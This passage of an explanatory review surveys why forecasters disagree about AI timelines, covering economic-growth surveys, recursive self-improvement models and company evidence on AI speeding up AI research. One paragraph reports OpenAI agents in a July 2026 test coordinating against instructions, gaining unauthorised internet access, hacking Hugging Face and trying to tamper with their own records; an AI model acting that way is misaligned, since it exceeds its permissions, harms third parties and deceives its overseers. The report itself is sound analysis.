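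The groups were much further apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close. The experts generally thought such fast progress implied AGI and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would probably prevent AGI from having such effects.

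METR warns that the sample is small and the experts are unrepresentative. It chose them for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

### AI's abilities and their economic effects

A much larger study found a similar pattern for economic growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, as in LEAP's, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants then forecast the American economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one.

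| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Yearly growth, late 2040s | Same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 7% to 20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 52 AI specialists | 5% to 20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 38 superforecasters | 5% to 15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 401 members of the public | 5% to 25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' estimates of the chance of rapid progress overlap heavily, but their forecasts of growth if it happens differ more. No group's median is close to 30%.

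To measure where economists disagree, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of their forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and used a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within a scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

Each term has one part that comes from individual economists' uncertainty and another that comes from differences between economists. For growth in the years to 2030, this gives:

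| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about its abilities. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree much more about AI's abilities than about its economic effects.

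Economists disagree widely about AI's abilities. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The 0.3% share is so small because they don't expect AI's abilities to affect growth much. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its chance from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same change would add more than three points.

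The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. If two economists forecast different growth only because one expects slow progress and the other expects moderate progress, the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects rather than its abilities. But economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. By my rough estimate, separating the scenarios would raise the share attributed to disagreement about abilities to about 2%, still far below 16%.

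A comparison with LEAP supports the main finding. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were about the same.

The study has weaknesses too. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues say this may have kept forecasts too close to past rates. And because the study breaks down disagreement about the economy, it can't explain why people give different dates for AGI.

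### How AI could speed up its own development

AGI dates may differ partly because forecasters disagree about whether AI will make AI research much faster. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI is 12 years away at today's pace. If one expects that pace to continue and the other expects it to triple after three years, the first will predict AGI in 12 years and the second in six, because the remaining nine years' worth of progress would take only three.

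*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an explosion could happen. Better AI systems would do more of the research, as if a company had hired more researchers, and would help build still better systems, which would do even more. A company can put improved software to work almost immediately, while improved chips require new factories that take years to build.

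OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if AI that matches experts costs no more to run than today's AI. This figure comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that models use on research tasks that last up to eight hours.

More researchers don't guarantee ever-faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the feedback is strong enough. They measure algorithms by how little computing power is needed to train a model to a given ability. With computing power and the number of human researchers held constant, progress keeps accelerating if:

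a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage change in the yearly amount of improvement when existing algorithms are 1% better, leaving aside any extra help from AI.
- b is the percentage change in that yearly amount when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage change in AI's capability when algorithms are 1% better.

If the total is exactly 1, algorithms improve by the same percentage every year. The percentage falls over time if the total is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. For example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress accelerates.

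The values can also change over time. If AI can write code but can't choose good experiments, b may fall as human judgement becomes the scarce resource. A shortage of computing power for experiments would have the same effect. The feedback could also improve AI at the skills used in AI research without making it much better at other work. That would bring forward an automated AI researcher more than an AGI that can do every office job.

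### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on the speed-ups engineers report. They conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster research isn't yet strong enough for this, though it seems to be growing stronger. Their estimate is rough, and AI companies hold most of the data that would improve it.

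Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think newer systems are approaching it. They also calculate what might happen once AI does all of the research. In their model, software quality A grows at the rate:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant that sets the speed, λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

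If the values of λ and β were swapped, the ratio of λ to β would be 0.72, each doubling would take 31% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than twelve years. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because in two of the three areas the 90% interval for the ratio extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could be higher.

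The model also omits the duration of large training runs, which can be three months or more, and any shortage of computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Their calculation shows that a rapid acceleration is possible, but it is only weak evidence that one is likely.

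### What the companies' own data show

Anthropic's best-known figure is its estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads, with people giving only high-level supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if Claude does 26% of the work, that doesn't imply a large speed-up. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the real effect could be larger, but we can't tell how much larger from the 26% figure.

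Anthropic has also estimated its pace of progress directly. In a public document in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a doubling matters because the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the August document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

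In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

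METR's November investigation, which led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts, is the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

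The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI causes 80% of the increase, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast using the 1.9 estimate, or 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4 estimate. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work.

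Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

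Employees report far larger gains than the test scores show. The Indian Express reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is less than five index points better, that doubling would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. But if people were really 12 times as productive and progress was only about twice as fast, something else, such as computing power, must be limiting progress. Employees may instead be overestimating how much AI helps them. The newest model had also been in use too briefly to affect most of the scores.

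OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests a smaller benefit. In its survey of OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. The true gain could be larger, because the question was hypothetical and colleagues contribute more than their working hours, but the estimate is still far below the factor of 12.

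OpenAI's data on completed work show rapid improvement from a low starting point. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

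There is fairly strong evidence that AI already speeds up research, but still only weak evidence that this acceleration can sustain itself. METR's finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because Anthropic kept adding computing power during the period METR studied, and progress could be twice as fast and still slow down if that growth stopped. But the 9% estimate from Cunningham and colleagues dates from September, before METR and OpenAI published their newest data, so it may already be too low.

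In the 2025 pilot, forecasters' disagreement about acceleration was too small to explain gaps of decades between their AGI dates. If a tripling of the pace would bring AGI six years closer, a difference of 12 percentage points in the probability of that tripling changes the average wait by less than nine months. METR didn't ask about acceleration after 2029, and forecasters might disagree more about that.

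### Trend lines and historical comparisons

The best-supported general explanation is that people reason from different parts of history. In the institute's eight-week study, the skeptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey reasoned similarly, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Forecasters who extend recent trends in AI give much less weight to how long earlier technologies took.

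The concerned group also used a historical comparison: the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Someone who compares AI with electricity and someone who compares it with the arrival of humans can both say they are using a base rate. The groups disagree about which comparison fits, and past frequencies can't settle that.

The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely to be right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being right. The skeptics tended to distrust such arguments for predicting the future and said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger.

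The skeptics may since have had the kind of evidence they wanted. Chan and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a test coordinated with each other, obtained internet access without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. The incident falls well short of an AI that can survive and spread on its own, but it is much closer to what the skeptics wanted than another theoretical argument would be.

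Several studies support this explanation, and it fits the superforecasters' low forecasts of AI test scores in 2022. But the evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts of their reasoning, and people may choose a historical comparison because it fits what they already believe. To show that the comparison causes the forecast, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to different methods.

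### Who takes part and whom they trust

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to work on it, so many of the AI specialists in a sample may have held that view before they gained any expertise. The institute also deliberately recruited people with opposing views for its eight-week debate, so the large gap between them doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

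Karger and colleagues' survey is a better test because, for its industry sample, they randomly selected research and engineering staff within companies that develop or apply advanced AI. The middle half of the AI specialists' answers about the chance of rapid progress was almost the same as the middle half of the economists' answers. If AI work mainly attracted people who expect rapid progress, the specialists should have given it a much higher chance. But half of the specialists worked on policy, and few of the invited company staff responded, so the result doesn't rule out a strong selection effect at particular companies. In Anthropic's own survey, for example, its employees were far more optimistic than the American public.

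People may also follow those whose judgement they trust. In the eight-week debate, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, although some might just want to agree with their friends. Either way, peers would tend to revise their forecasts together, and a gap between two groups could last for years even if everyone in both was reasonable.

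The institute also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early readers suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The study had only 22 participants and reported no personality tests, so these are only ideas for future research.

### Money and other incentives

AI companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and withheld its most useful evidence. He adds that the results came out less than two weeks before the company planned to go public at a $1.4 trillion valuation. He also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

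These are good reasons to want an independent check, but AI companies also have reasons to understate their progress. If Anthropic had admitted in August that research had become twice as fast, it would have been acknowledging that it had reached its own warning threshold. That gave it a reason to report a lower figure, and METR criticized its public estimate as too low. Regulators are also more likely to step in if they believe AI is about to improve itself without human help.

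Chan's co-authors are similarly mixed. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers profit from excitement about AI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work at universities. The paper calls for closer oversight of AI companies.

Incentives could still affect forecasts less deliberately, for instance if people find it easier to believe in work they have given their careers to. None of these studies compares employees who own shares in an AI company with similar people who don't, so they can't show how large the effect is.

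### Slow adoption

In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting only modest growth from powerful AI. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

But adoption doesn't fully explain why the groups forecast different growth. If AI progresses rapidly, the AI specialists and the economists both expect people to use it in about 60% of working hours in 2050, but the specialists forecast much faster growth. Superforecasters expect AI use in only 33% of working hours, yet they forecast slightly higher growth than the economists. The groups must also disagree about how much AI adds when people use it, or about what else will happen to the economy.

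Slow adoption explains even less of the disagreement about AGI dates. The researchers surveyed in ESPAI were told to ignore adoption, and the Metaculus tests don't require any company to use the system. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research before law firms or hospitals adopt it. Slow adoption could still delay progress, because AI companies need customers' money to buy more computing power. A forecaster who expects businesses to be slow to pay for AI therefore has some reason to expect AGI later, even if she thinks AI will soon do most AI research.
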